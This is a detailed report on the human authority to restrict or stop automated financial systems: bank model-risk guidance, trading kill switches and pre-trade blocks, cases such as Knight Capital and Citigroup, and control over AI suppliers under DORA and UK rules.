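| Subject | 2011 guidance (SR 11-7) | 2026 guidance (SR 26-2) |
|---|---|---|
| Power to restrict | "Control staff should have the authority to restrict the use of models" | No equivalent sentence; challengers should have the standing and influence "to effect any change" |
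| Serious flaws at validation | No use, or very tight constraints, until the bank resolves them; rejection if they are too severe | Validation clarifies whether "corrective actions may be warranted" |
| Results outside the bank's thresholds | Adjustment, recalibration or redevelopment "is warranted" | The same steps "may be warranted" |
| Overrides | Record the reasons, track the results and treat a high rate as a warning | No mention |
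| Use before validation is complete | Documented and disclosed, with compensating controls | Possible for urgent business needs, with limits on use or closer monitoring as examples of controls |
| Evidence of influence | A pattern of models changed because of validation | No mention |
| Periodic review | At least once a year | Depends on the model and on practical constraints |
| Inventory | Lists restrictions and exceptions | Holds enough information to understand the risks |

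One could argue that little has changed. A bank that takes effective challenge seriously still has someone with the standing to effect "any change", and that person can presumably get the credit model switched off. The Federal Reserve and the other agencies also ask banks to identify who is responsible for key activities and to deal with conflicts of interest between those who build models and those who check them.

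But in a dispute, a validator who has only influence must persuade the head of lending, or someone above him, before the model stops, while one with authority can restrict it first and argue afterwards. This matters most when delay is expensive. The 2026 guidance also mentions limits on use only for models that have not yet passed validation. For a model that deteriorates later, it suggests adjusting, recalibrating or rebuilding the model, or adding an overlay (a correction to its output), but does not list restricting or withdrawing it. The old guidance included limits on use among the ordinary tools, and a covering letter, the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco's *SR 11-7 Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), listed restrictions among the steps senior management should make sure were taken where appropriate.

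The agencies did not explain each omission. In general, they aimed to clarify the principles and fit them to each bank's size and risk, after fifteen years of supervisory experience and industry feedback. The law firm Davis Polk quotes their wish "to reduce unnecessary burden" and reports a widespread view that the old guidance was too prescriptive but unclear in key areas. Examiners had also long treated it as if it were law. The complaint is fair because guidance is not binding by itself, and a small bank could put a lot of work into validating a model that hardly mattered. The new guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

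The agencies could have fixed these problems without removing the sentence on restriction. It took up one line, and giving someone the authority to restrict a model places little burden on a bank until that person uses it. A bank may well keep its old policy, but if it removes that authority, examiners can no longer criticise it simply for departing from the guidance. They would need to show a violation of law or an unsafe or unsound practice, and the threshold for the latter has risen.

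### The exclusion of generative and agentic AI

The 2026 guidance does not cover generative AI, which produces text and other content, or agentic AI, which takes actions, because the agencies consider such systems "novel and rapidly evolving". It does cover other machine-learning models, such as the credit model. For systems it does not cover, a bank should rely on its own risk management and governance to choose suitable controls.

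There is a technical argument for the exclusion. The guidance defines a model as something that produces quantitative estimates, and many of its checks compare an estimate with an outcome. A bank can test a predicted default rate of 3% against the actual rate, but it is less clear how to do this for an agent that reads a file, writes to an employer and summarises the reply. Applying old tests badly might give a bank false confidence. But the exclusion means a simple statistical score gets more detailed guidance than an agent that could do more damage.

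The OCC announced that the agencies would soon ask for information on how banks use AI, including agents, and banks supported the plan (ABA Banking Journal, 2026). In November the OCC also gave its examiners a framework for AI systems to supplement model risk management.

*Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, in American Banker, accepts that the old framework did not suit large language models, but objects to "removing a framework without replacing it". Under the old guidance, each model had an owner, an independent validator and performance thresholds. The article asks whether a bank could name the individual accountable for every agent in its critical processes "without making a phone call first". It adds that agents pass their output to one another, so errors can spread. The objection about accountability seems stronger than the one about spreading errors,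 because both the 2011 and the 2026 guidance ask banks to consider how models interact.

Regulators in the UK and Canada define models more broadly than the US does. The UK's PRA includes models with qualitative output, partly to catch AI that recommends products to customers. It also asks banks to consider applying its principles to complex rule-based systems, which the US guidance leaves out. When the PRA consulted in 2022, eleven respondents commented on AI, and they broadly agreed that the principles were sufficient for it. This is weak evidence about agents, since few banks had agents to consider then. The later guideline from Canada's OSFI asks banks to plan for autonomous decisions and for models that reset their own parameters. It does not explain how to validate an agent either, but it makes clear that an agent needs an approver.

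### The London Whale

Formal authority to reject a model does not help much if the people who hold it give way under pressure, as happened at JPMorgan Chase. In 2012 the bank's Chief Investment Office, which invested its surplus deposits, lost at least $6.2 billion on credit derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on whether companies can pay their debts. Other traders called one of the office's London staff the "London Whale" because his positions were so large.

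In January 2012, the office pushed the bank over its limit for value at risk (VaR), an estimate of the loss a portfolio should exceed on only about one trading day in twenty. The bank raised the limit temporarily, and at the end of the month it adopted a new VaR model for the office. The office's reported VaR fell from $132 million to $66 million. The US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations reported in March 2013 that the new model had ended the breach and allowed the traders to take more risk.

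JPMorgan's internal task force had described in January 2013 how the model was approved. The bank's validators, the Model Review Group, noticed that staff ran it on spreadsheets and copied data by hand. They approved it anyway, with a plan for the office to automate the process, although they had no good reason to believe it could do so in time. Nobody followed up, and the office did not automate the process. The task force also found some evidence that pressure from the office had led the validators to hurry, which may have made them more willing to overlook the flaws.

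To measure how much a rate had changed, the spreadsheets mistakenly divided the change by the sum of the old and new rates instead of their average. If a rate rose from 100 to 110, the result was 10 ÷ 210, or about 4.8%, when it should have been 10 ÷ 105, or about 9.5%. The task force thought the error had probably halved the measured volatility and so lowered the VaR.

The traders had no reason to look for a mistake that made their positions seem safer. The Federal Reserve and OCC had warned in 2011 that users are less likely to challenge a result that gives them an advantage. There were other warnings. The Senate subcommittee counted more than 330 breaches of the office's risk limits and advisory thresholds in the first four months of 2012. In February, a different risk model estimated that the portfolio could lose $6.3 billion in a year, and a senior risk manager in the office dismissed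 the result. JPMorgan went back to the old VaR model in May, after the traders had built up the positions but before most of the losses on them.

SR 11-7 had been in force for nine months when the bank adopted the new model, so its sentence on the authority to restrict did not prevent the loss. The validators had the power to withhold approval and did not use it. This weakens the case that dropping the sentence in 2026 made banks less safe. However, the old guidance gave supervisors a standard they could apply to the bank before any loss occurred. For example, they could have asked why nobody had checked the automation plan. Under the current rules, they would have to argue that a few fragile spreadsheets could reasonably be expected to cause material harm to a bank that later reported a record profit of about $21 billion for that year.

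### Two Sigma

JPMorgan's validators noticed a weakness in the model and approved it anyway. Employees at the fund manager Two Sigma found a weakness in models already in use, and the firm left it in place for more than four years.

Two Sigma invests its clients' money largely according to computer models. In January 2025, the SEC found that employees had recognised by March 2019 that certain staff could change some of the models' settings without adequate controls. Two Sigma did not properly address the problem until August 2023. In the meantime, one employee made unauthorised changes to more than a dozen models, which led the firm to make investments it would not otherwise have made, with gains for some clients and losses for others. Two Sigma repaid the affected funds and accounts $165 million and agreed to pay $90 million in penalties, without admitting or denying the findings.

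Two Sigma is an investment adviser, not a bank, so SR 11-7 did not apply to it. The SEC relied instead on advisers' duties to their clients, including the duties to have adequate written procedures and to supervise staff. The SEC separately found that Two Sigma's separation agreements had required some departing employees to state that they had not filed a complaint with any government agency, which it considered an obstacle to whistleblowing.

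The weakness also undermined the approval process. If staff can alter a model after validation, the model in use may not be the one the validator approved. A control function with the authority to restrict models could have suspended those with open settings until engineers locked them. That would have meant taking a profitable model out of use over a problem that had not yet cost anyone money. Without such authority, the employees who knew about the weakness had to persuade someone else to prioritize the repair.

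## Stopping a trading algorithm

A bank can take a week to decide whether to restrict its credit model, because one week's loans are a small part of its business. But a faulty trading algorithm can build a ruinous position before the person monitoring it has finished reading the first alert. Trading rules therefore rely heavily on limits that block orders automatically. Staff watch for problems the limits miss and can use a kill switch to cancel orders in an emergency.

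In Europe, these controls come from RTS 6, the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017). The UK kept its own version after leaving the EU. The rules apply when a computer determines any part of an order, such as its timing, price or size. ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), which is non-binding guidance for firms and national authorities, says the rules still apply if a trader approves each order.

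### From the algorithm to the exchange

Before a trading algorithm's order leaves the firm, software checks its price against a price collar, the range of prices the firm allows. If a share trades at around €50 and the collar is 5% on either side, the software would block an order to buy at €500. Under Article 15 of RTS 6, the firm must set collars separately for different instruments and apply them both to single orders and over a period of time.

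The software also checks the order's size against two limits, one on its value in money and one on its volume, the number of shares. A firm needs both, because an order for a million shares at five cents each costs only €50,000 but may be more than normally trades in that stock in a week.

A message limit caps how often the algorithm can submit, change or cancel orders. An algorithm stuck in a loop could place and withdraw the same small order thousands of times. Each order would look normal, and the firm might not buy a single share, but the volume of messages could slow the exchange for everyone.

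Article 15 also requires a throttle on repeated execution, which counts how many times a strategy has run and disables the trading system after a preset number. The system stays off until a designated member of staff turns it back on, so if staff are inattentive, the firm loses some business but the error does not grow. Under most forms of monitoring, trading would continue until somebody stepped in.

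Under Article 16 of RTS 6, the trader in charge of an algorithm must monitor its orders in real time once they reach the exchange, and so must a risk function that does not report to that trader. In ESMA's view, the head of the trading desk is not independent enough for the risk role, and an IT department lacks the powers and tools to challenge a trader. The firm's systems must raise an alert within five seconds of the relevant event. The people monitoring the orders have no fixed deadline but must act "as soon as possible". They might stop the algorithm in one instrument, for one client or altogether.

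### Hard and soft blocks

The strength of these limits depends on the rules about who can bypass them. After a 2022 flash crash in Nordic markets, ESMA and national authorities reviewed firms' pre-trade controls in 2024. They found that most firms had such controls but ran them in different ways, and not always robustly. In response, ESMA published a briefing in February 2026 that distinguishes hard blocks from soft blocks.

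A hard block is a limit that traders cannot override, and ESMA considers hard blocks mandatory under RTS 6. ESMA does not count a limit as a hard block if a trader or the trading desk can release the order, even after a delay. Traders must not get around the limit by splitting a blocked order into smaller ones, and another person's consent is not enough for an override. The firm must first review the limit, with its risk and compliance staff involved.

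Article 15 allows a firm to send a blocked order, but only for a specific trade in exceptional circumstances. The risk function must verify the order and a designated person must authorise it, so the trading desk cannot make the decision alone.

A soft block warns the trader at a lower threshold, and the trader can dismiss the warning. ESMA strongly recommends soft blocks but does not require them. It suggests that dismissing a warning should take some effort, such as retyping the order's details, and that repeated warnings should alert the monitoring staff.

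A hard block can stop a valid order when a client most needs it, and this will happen often at a firm that sets its hard limits close to its normal trade sizes. A soft block lets a trader override the warning, which is useful for orders that are unusual but deliberate. It offers much less protection against typing mistakes, because a trader who has just made one does not know it and is badly placed to judge whether the warning is a false alarm.

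### Limits on the whole order

Large orders rarely reach the exchange in one piece. If a fund wants to sell €30 million of shares, an algorithm may send 300 orders of €100,000 over the day to avoid pushing down the price. Traders call the original order the parent order and the smaller ones child orders.

If a firm caps each child order at €1 million and a trader enters a €30 billion sale by mistake, the algorithm can split it into 300,000 child orders of €100,000 each, all of which pass the check. ESMA therefore expects firms to limit the parent order too, which would stop the sale before the algorithm splits it.

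But a limit on the parent order would not help if the trader entered the right amount and the algorithm failed to register that it had already sold the full €30 million. It would keep selling through child orders, each small enough to be accepted. So ESMA also expects firms to check that the child orders do not add up to more than the parent. Knight Capital's loss in 2012 came from this kind of error, whereas Citigroup's in 2022 began with a wrong parent order.

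### What a kill switch does

Article 12 requires a firm to be able to immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders on any or all of the exchanges where it trades. The firm must also be able to tell which algorithm, trader, desk or client is behind each order. Otherwise it could not cancel the faulty orders without cancelling all the others.

Firms asked whether this meant a single button for all their systems. ESMA's *Kill functionality* (2017) does not require one. A firm may combine several switches and procedures, but one decision must be enough to withdraw all its orders, or any subset, at once.

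The kill switch cancels only orders that have not yet traded. Suppose an algorithm has sent orders to buy €600 million of shares, and €400 million of them have traded by the time someone presses the switch. The switch cancels the remaining €200 million, but the firm still owns €400 million of shares it did not want. It must either sell them, perhaps at a loss, or hold them while their price moves. Cancelling orders also does not by itself stop the algorithm from sending new ones. Article 14 of RTS 6 separately requires arrangements for shutting the algorithm down and for managing its remaining orders and positions.

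SS5/18, the UK PRA's supervisory statement on algorithmic trading (PRA, 2018), defines "kill-switch" controls more broadly. These controls, which may be manual or automatic, stop trading or block a user's access, and a person has to restart trading afterwards. The PRA expects each firm to assign an owner for the controls, to write down what happens to outstanding orders and who may restart trading, and to test the controls periodically, including how fast they work.

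SS5/18 is clearer about authority than the PRA's later principles on models. It expects a firm's risk managers to have the authority "to challenge and ultimately restrict" algorithmic trading.

### The American rule and the exchange's own powers

In the United States, the SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access* (2010) introduced Rule 15c3-5, which focuses on keeping bad orders out of the market. A broker must set a credit threshold for each customer and a capital threshold for its own trading. The broker's controls must reject any order that would take the total over either threshold, has an unreasonable price or size, or looks like a duplicate.

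The SEC staff's *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014) explain that these controls must be automatic if any electronic system helps carry out the trade. The broker must generally have direct and exclusive control over them, so a customer cannot raise its own credit limit during the day.

The broker chooses the thresholds, but it should be able to show how each one meaningfully limits its exposure. FindKnowDo's *FINRA Highlights Compliance Focus for 2026* reports that the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which oversees US brokers, found firms with unreasonable thresholds.

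Under the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017), known as RTS 7, an exchange can also cancel a firm's unexecuted orders, for example after suspending the firm. It can cancel completed trades if its own trading system or volatility safeguards malfunction, but this does not help a firm whose algorithm bought the wrong shares on an exchange that was working properly. US exchanges have rules on clearly erroneous trades, but the other party to a trade may already have resold the shares. A firm therefore cannot count on an exchange to reverse its mistakes.

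### A worked example

Suppose a faulty algorithm sends ten buy orders a second, each for €1 million and within the firm's size limit. If every order trades immediately, the firm's exposure grows by €10 million for every second the algorithm runs.

| What stops the algorithm | Time | Orders | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| An automatic cap of €20 million on the total | 2 seconds | 20 | €20 million |
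| A person who reacts the instant an alert appears, at the five-second limit | 5 seconds | 50 | €50 million |
| A person who presses the kill switch after a minute | 60 seconds | 600 | €600 million |

A minute is quick for someone who has to notice the alert, work out which algorithm is at fault and decide to stop it, but the exposure by then is 30 times what the cap would allow. If the firm trained its staff to react in 30 seconds, the exposure would fall to €300 million, or 15 times the cap. The cap would limit the exposure to €20 million even if no one were watching.

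The cap works this well only if it counts orders as the firm sends them, as RTS 6 requires for its pre-trade limits. If the software waits for trade reports that arrive three seconds late, the firm will send another €30 million of orders before the cap stops it. The firm also needs a limit on its overall exposure, because twenty algorithms capped at €20 million each could together buy €400 million of shares.

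Another advantage of a cap is that it works even if nobody understands the algorithm. ESMA notes that some firms now generate trading signals with neural networks or generative AI, and that these signals often lead to orders without human intervention. A firm may be unable to explain why such a system is buying, but it can still add up the system's orders and apply the cap.

Automatic limits are less useful against slow errors. An algorithm that loses a little on every trade, or manipulates prices with small orders, may never reach the cap. A cap can also block a client's legitimate €50 million order, and after a few such incidents somebody will probably raise the cap. So people still have to watch for problems the limits miss, review the limits and decide what to do with €20 million of unwanted shares. But a firm should not rely on people to react in time to stop an algorithm that spends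 €10 million a second.

### Knight Capital, August 2012

Knight handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. Its order router, SMARS, received parent orders and sent child orders to exchanges. The New York Stock Exchange planned to launch on 1 August 2012 a programme for retail investors' orders, and Knight wrote new code for SMARS so that its customers could take part. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes what went wrong.

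The new code was supposed to replace an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never removed from its servers. To activate the new code, Knight reused a flag, a yes-or-no marker on an order, that had once activated Power Peg. In 2005 Knight had moved the part of the software that counted completed trades and signalled Power Peg to stop, and it did not retest Power Peg afterwards. If an order activated Power Peg, the function would keep sending child orders however many shares had already traded.

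From 27 July, Knight installed the new code on SMARS's eight servers in stages, but a technician missed one of them. Knight had no written procedure requiring a second person to check the work. On the missed server, the reused flag still activated Power Peg.

The first warnings came at about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August. Before the market opened at 9:30, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, staff generally did not read them, and nobody acted on them.

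Over the next 45 minutes, SMARS turned 212 small customer orders into millions of child orders. Knight traded more than 397 million shares in 154 stocks. In 37 of these stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half of trading. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy, and had sold short about $3.15 billion of other shares, which it did not own.

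When the market opened, senior staff at Knight saw a large position building up in an account with a $2 million limit. Knight had not connected this limit to any control that could block orders. If the position grew at a steady pace, it passed $2 million in less than a second. The monitoring screen did not display the limit or raise an alarm, and it lagged when trading was heavy. Because the account held positions from several sources, staff could not quickly tell where the new ones came from.

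Knight's technology team tried to find the fault while SMARS kept trading. In one attempt, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly. This was a natural guess, since the trouble had started the day the code went live, but it made the problem worse because incoming orders then activated Power Peg on those servers too. The team could have stopped the orders without knowing the cause by disconnecting SMARS from the market. But Knight had no procedure for halting SMARS when it behaved abnormally, and it had not told its technology staff when to disconnect a malfunctioning system.

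Knight lost more than $460 million, over $10 million for each minute of runaway trading. The SEC believed a simple double-check of the servers could have prevented the loss. Knight had also missed a warning in October 2011, when one of its desks mistakenly used test data from a weekend exercise to generate live quotes and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system but did not broadly consider whether its other systems could send erroneous orders. It agreed to pay $12 million, without admitting or denying the findings, in what the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under the market access rule.

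### Citigroup, May 2022

Citigroup's London trading firm had many more controls than Knight's router, and they stopped most of a far larger error. On the morning of 2 May 2022, a UK bank holiday, the firm received a request to sell 24,800 futures contracts on a world share index. The deal would expose Citigroup to a fall in share prices, so a trader set out to hedge part of the risk by selling a $58 million basket of European shares.

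A tool for building such baskets was unavailable, so the trader entered the order directly into the order system. The trader typed 58 million into the quantity field instead of the value field. According to the FCA, this created an order for 58 million units of the index, which came to $444 billion of shares in 349 companies.

The trader then checked a field that normally shows the basket's value. The field's price feed was down, so the software multiplied the quantity by −1 and showed −58,000,000, the number the trader expected for a $58 million sale. Other fields on the same screen showed the true total.

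At 8:56 a pop-up listed 711 warnings, but only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. The PRA counted 65 hard blocks among them, and the rest were soft. One soft block applied to baskets over $100 million, but its message could not show the size of this basket because price data was missing. The trader overrode the soft blocks without reading the whole list. The hard blocks stopped $248 billion of the basket. The trader then clicked "OK" in a final box to confirm the remaining total of about $196 billion.

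After a few more orders failed, an algorithm began to sell the remaining $189 billion in slices scheduled over the rest of the day. Automatic controls suspended orders worth $163 billion after those orders had begun to trade. One of these controls suspended sales of a stock if its price moved by 15%. In March 2020, when the pandemic made markets volatile, staff had raised this threshold from 5%, and nobody had reviewed it since. At 5%, the control would have suspended more orders.

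Human monitoring failed almost completely. Because of staff leave, the team that usually watched these orders had handed monitoring to another desk six minutes before the trader entered the basket. That desk received 284 alerts about unusually large orders and escalated none of them. As the market fell, the desk's staff called other trading desks and checked news services to find out why. A separate monitoring team's system filtered out most of the alerts, and the team emailed about the problem at 9:31, twenty minutes after the trader had cancelled the basket.

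At 9:07, the trader noticed a large and fast-growing bet against European shares on a risk screen. The trader tried several times to cancel the basket of orders and succeeded at 9:10:30. By then Citigroup had sold $1.4 billion of shares, and it lost $48 million. An index of European shares outside the UK fell by just over 4% within five minutes of the first sales.

Citigroup's New York desk had used a hard block on the total value of a basket since 2013. The London desk had none, and the FCA concluded that one would have stopped the entire order. Citigroup added one there eleven days after the incident, with a limit of $4 billion, 69 times the size of the intended trade. If a trader typed one extra zero into the correct field, the resulting $580 million basket would fall below this limit, and whether it was stopped would depend on the soft warnings and the limits for individual stocks.

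In May 2024, the FCA fined the firm £27.8 million and the PRA fined it £33.9 million, both after a 30% discount for settling. The case was the PRA's first enforcement action under its algorithmic trading rules, according to 11KBW (2024), the barristers' chambers that advised the PRA. The PRA considered the failures more serious because it had repeatedly criticised the firm's trading controls since 2018, as had the firm's own risk and compliance staff. It also found that the firm had tested its systems individually, but not how an order moved through several of them. Such tests might have exposed the gaps.

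### The cost of stopping

The Citigroup basket was supposed to be a hedge, and stopping a hedge creates its own risk. The trader expected the client's deal to leave the bank with about $1.075 billion of exposure to share prices. A bank that took on this exposure and then stopped hedging it altogether would lose about $21 million if the market fell by 2%.

Blocking half of a trade can be worse than blocking all of it, as Citigroup had found in May 2018. A client wanted to move shares from another bank, which required Citigroup to buy and sell the same 3,516,027 shares at the closing price. The exchange correctly rejected both orders because each exceeded its €20 million limit. The monitoring desk saw only the rejected purchase and did not know it was one side of a pair. It split the purchase in two and got an order for 2 million shares into the closing auction. Without a matching sale, the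 purchase pushed up the price. The price fell back the next morning, and Citigroup lost $2.7 million.

Stopping can also harm other investors. Market makers continually offer to buy and sell, and if a large one withdraws its offers, others may find nobody to trade with at a reasonable price. Under Article 14 of RTS 6, a firm must therefore be able to shut down an algorithm without creating disorderly trading conditions. SS5/18 asks risk managers to plan for the consequences if a malfunction stops trading, such as contracts the firm cannot fulfil and exposures above its limits.

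These costs give people reasons not to press the switch. The revenue a desk loses while its algorithm is off is easy to measure, but nobody can be sure how much a timely stop saved. Someone who keeps looking for the cause also appears diligent while postponing the decision whether to stop the algorithm. Knight's staff looked for the cause while SMARS kept trading, although the SEC did not report that commercial pressure influenced them.

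Firms can make an algorithm easier to stop. If staff can trace each order to its algorithm, they can stop one strategy and leave the others running, so they don't need to be as certain before they act. A firm can also tell its engineers in advance to disconnect any system that exceeds its position limit, even if they don't yet know the cause. The PRA similarly expects the kill-switch procedure to set out the factors to consider when deciding whether to stop or restart.

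Restarting needs as much care as stopping, because people may want to resume trading before they understand the fault. At Citigroup, monitoring staff had authority to release suspended orders back to the market. If one of them had mistaken the suspensions for false alarms before the trader cancelled the basket, they could have restarted some of the $163 billion of erroneous sales.

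## Keeping control when a supplier runs the system

Knight Capital could have disconnected its order router at any time, because it owned the software and the servers. Banks now get many of their most important automated systems from other companies. A 2026 survey of UK financial firms by the Bank of England and the FCA found that suppliers provided 53% of the AI systems that firms rated as high materiality, up from 35% in 2024 (Wraight, 2026, *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*). About 77% of respondents reported deep knowledge of the AI systems they had built themselves, but only 24% reported it for suppliers' systems. For those systems, 81% relied on contracts and suppliers' assurances.

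Suppose the failing credit model belongs to a supplier and runs on its servers. The bank's policy may give the head of model risk full authority to suspend it, but she can do so on a Sunday only if the bank's own engineers can cut the connection. How long the bank can then leave the model off depends on what it has ready to replace it.

### Outsourcing the work but not the responsibility

Regulators in Europe, the UK and the US agree that a bank remains responsible for work it pays a supplier to do. The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, covers the technology that financial firms use, including what they buy, and holds them fully responsible for meeting their legal obligations when they buy a service. The three US banking agencies took the same position in their June 2023 joint guidance on third-party relationships. For trading,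 ESMA wrote in its February 2026 briefing that a firm using a supplier's algorithm is "fully and solely responsible" for complying with the trading rules, even if the supplier is outside the EU and has no licence there.

The European Banking Authority (EBA), the EU agency that writes standards for banks, has had guidelines on outsourcing since 2019. Because DORA now covers technology services, the EBA proposed in July 2025 to rewrite its guidelines for other services. Under the draft, a bank's management body stays fully accountable for outsourced activities, according to A&O Shearman's *EBA consults on draft guidelines for third-party risk management* (2025). The law firm DLA Piper (2026) expected a final version by April 2026, though possibly later, followed by a grace period of probably two years for updating contracts.

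This division matters for intervention because a bank may outsource both a system and its replacement. A customer service chatbot is a technology service under DORA. If the bank plans to send customers to a contractor's call centre when the chatbot fails, the call centre contract would probably come under the EBA's guidelines. Firms that responded to the consultation asked for a clearer line between the two kinds of service. A call centre whose staff read out answers from an AI tool, for example, could be hard to classify.

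Leaving responsibility with the bank makes sense because otherwise a bank could escape a rule by signing a contract with a supplier, and the supervisor would have to pursue a software company over which it may have little power. But the principle mainly determines who is accountable for a failure. TSB was responsible for the platform that SABIS built, but that responsibility did not help its staff repair the platform when it broke down.

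### ESMA's standard

ESMA goes further, saying outsourcing contracts should give a firm the "unconditional capacity to monitor, suspend, or terminate" algorithmic trading without needing the supplier's consent or intervention.

A bank may not need a supplier's consent to stop an algorithm but still depend on the supplier to do it. A contract might let the bank stop the algorithm whenever it likes but require it to phone the supplier, whose engineer then turns the algorithm off. If the engineer takes ten minutes to answer, the bad trades continue for ten more minutes. To meet ESMA's standard, the bank needs a cut-off on its own side. For example, it could route the algorithm's orders through its own gateway, a server that passes them on to the exchange, and close the gateway when something goes wrong. If the supplier's servers send orders straight to the exchange in the bank's name, the bank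 may have no cut-off of its own.

The firm also needs information to know when to use the cut-off. ESMA expects the firm to have continuing access to the algorithm's performance data, test documents and records. In *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU*, the law firm CMS notes that unregulated companies increasingly develop and sell trading algorithms. CMS advises trading firms to check whether their contracts give them enough information and control.

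The briefing covers only trading. DORA applies to all kinds of technology, but its list of contract terms deals mainly with ending a service and does not explicitly include a right to suspend one immediately. A bank could still usefully apply ESMA's standard to a credit or fraud model by asking whether it could stop the model immediately if it could not reach the supplier.

### What the contract should provide

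DORA's strictest contract terms apply to services that support "critical or important functions", roughly those whose failure would seriously damage the bank's finances, its service to customers or its compliance with the law. A fraud filter would normally qualify, but a tool that drafts internal newsletters would not.

For important services, the bank, an auditor it appoints and its supervisor must have unrestricted rights of access, inspection and audit. If an inspection would affect the rights of the supplier's other clients, the parties can agree on another form of assurance, such as an independent auditor's report. These rights work well for checking security or backups, because an auditor can look at the servers and the records. They are less useful for a large AI model, because an auditor cannot tell from its billions of numerical settings how it will treat a particular payment. The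 bank usually learns more by sending the model test cases and checking the answers, which it can do without visiting the supplier.

Notice of changes is probably the weakest of the contractual protections for AI. Under DORA, the supplier must report developments that might materially affect its ability to provide the service at the agreed level. Service levels often measure things such as speed and availability. A new version of a model could improve on both and still flag a different set of payments as suspicious. Unless the contract includes such behaviour in the service level or requires notice of every new version, the supplier may not have to report the change.

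Members of a UK forum on AI in finance discussed how little control firms may have over suppliers' updates, which often come at short notice, according to the Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026). They also saw a risk that many firms would be affected at once. For trading algorithms, ESMA suggests that firms consider retesting after a machine-learning component is retrained or an outside data feed is replaced, but a firm can do this only if it knows about the change.

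DORA requires contracts to let the bank terminate if the supplier seriously breaks the law or the contract, has evident weaknesses in managing its technology risks, or prevents supervisors from doing their job. The bank must also be able to terminate when its monitoring reveals circumstances that could alter how the service performs, including material changes. This last ground is helpful for AI because a bank that discovers a troubling new version does not have to prove that the supplier broke the contract. But termination has a notice period, during which the model could reject many applicants, so the bank also needs a technical way to stop using the service before the contract ends.

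A bank that stops using a supplier's service needs a plan for what happens next. For important functions, the European Union requires banks to have documented exit plans that are "sufficiently tested" and periodically reviewed. A bank must be able to leave without disrupting its business, breaking rules or reducing the quality of its service to clients. The contract must also set a transition period in which the supplier keeps providing the service while the bank moves to another supplier or takes the work in-house. The US guidance of 2023 adds a third option, which is to give up the activity.

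A transition period helps only if the supplier is still able and willing to work. The PRA therefore asks UK banks to plan separately for a "stressed exit", for example after the supplier has failed. The bank may then get no transition period, and it needs either a substitute or a way to do the work without one.

Before signing a contract, a bank under DORA must consider whether it could easily replace the supplier and whether it already depends on the same company for other important services. With AI, a backup supplier can be less independent than it looks. A bank might keep a second fraud-detection company in reserve and later discover that both companies use the same developer's model. Even a separate model would need its own instructions and thresholds, because the bank tuned the existing ones to the first model. And if a popular model fails, other banks will want the same substitute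 at the same time.

The last resort is to do the work by hand or with simpler software. UK banks have had to set a limit on how much disruption to each important service is tolerable, and since March 2025 they have had to be able to stay within that limit in severe but plausible circumstances. People are a good fallback for small volumes. For large volumes, the bank has to keep enough staff who remember how to do the work, which uses up some of the savings from the AI system.

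### Overseeing the supplier directly

A single bank has little influence over a cloud company that serves thousands of firms, so the EU and the UK have given financial regulators some power over the most important suppliers.

In the EU, ESMA and its sister agencies for banking and insurance jointly designate these suppliers. They consider how badly a failure would affect the financial system, how important the supplier's customers are and how hard the supplier would be to replace. They first collected the registers of technology contracts that DORA requires financial firms to keep, as described in ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025). In November 2025 they published a list of 19 suppliers, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft, according to the law firm TLT's *EU regulators designate critical ICT third-party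 providers under DORA*. None of the 19 was primarily a developer of AI models.

One of the three agencies becomes the Lead Overseer of each supplier. It can demand documents, investigate, inspect the supplier's premises and recommend changes, for example to security or subcontracting. If the supplier withholds information, obstructs an inspection or does not report how it has acted on a recommendation, the overseer can charge it a penalty of up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover for each day of delay, for up to six months. A supplier with yearly turnover of €36.5 billion would pay up to €1 million a day, or roughly €180 million over six months.

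A supplier does not have to make these payments just for rejecting a recommendation. It has 60 days to say whether it will follow the recommendation or explain why not, and the overseer can make an inadequate answer public. Any further pressure has to come through the banks. National authorities tell banks about the risks the overseer found. If a bank does not deal with them adequately, its authority can warn it and then, as a last resort, order it to suspend some or all of its use of the service until the supplier has addressed the risks. The authority can also require the bank to end the contract if necessary.

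This power can stop a system, but only slowly. The periods for the supplier's answer and the bank's response could total four months, and the authority must then give the bank time to carry out its exit plan. An authority would also hesitate to suspend a service that banks cannot replace, because customers would suffer first. The threat of suspension is therefore most credible where banks have working exit plans. The overseer has no powers over suppliers that are not on the list, although national authorities can still order a bank to end practices that violate DORA.

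The UK has designated fewer suppliers. The Treasury decides whom to designate as a "critical third party", usually on the regulators' recommendation. The first four, designated from 13 July 2026, were units of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. On 17 November the Treasury added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3, which provide services such as investment software, market data and payment processing (Wraight, 2026, *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*).

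The Bank of England, the PRA and the FCA can make rules for these suppliers, collect information from them and take enforcement action, according to the Bank's *Critical Third Parties (CTPs)*. The law firm Linklaters explains in *UK designates four tech firms as critical to financial system* that the suppliers must assess themselves every year and discuss the main risks with the regulators at an annual meeting. From 2027, financial firms will also have to give regulators more detail about the suppliers they depend on, which should make it easier to see when many firms use the same supplier.

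In the spring, Parliament's Treasury Committee criticised the Treasury for not committing to designate the major AI and cloud providers by the end of 2026, according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026). The big cloud companies are now designated, but OpenAI and Anthropic are not. Some banks use those developers' models through a designated cloud company, which brings part of the supply chain under oversight.

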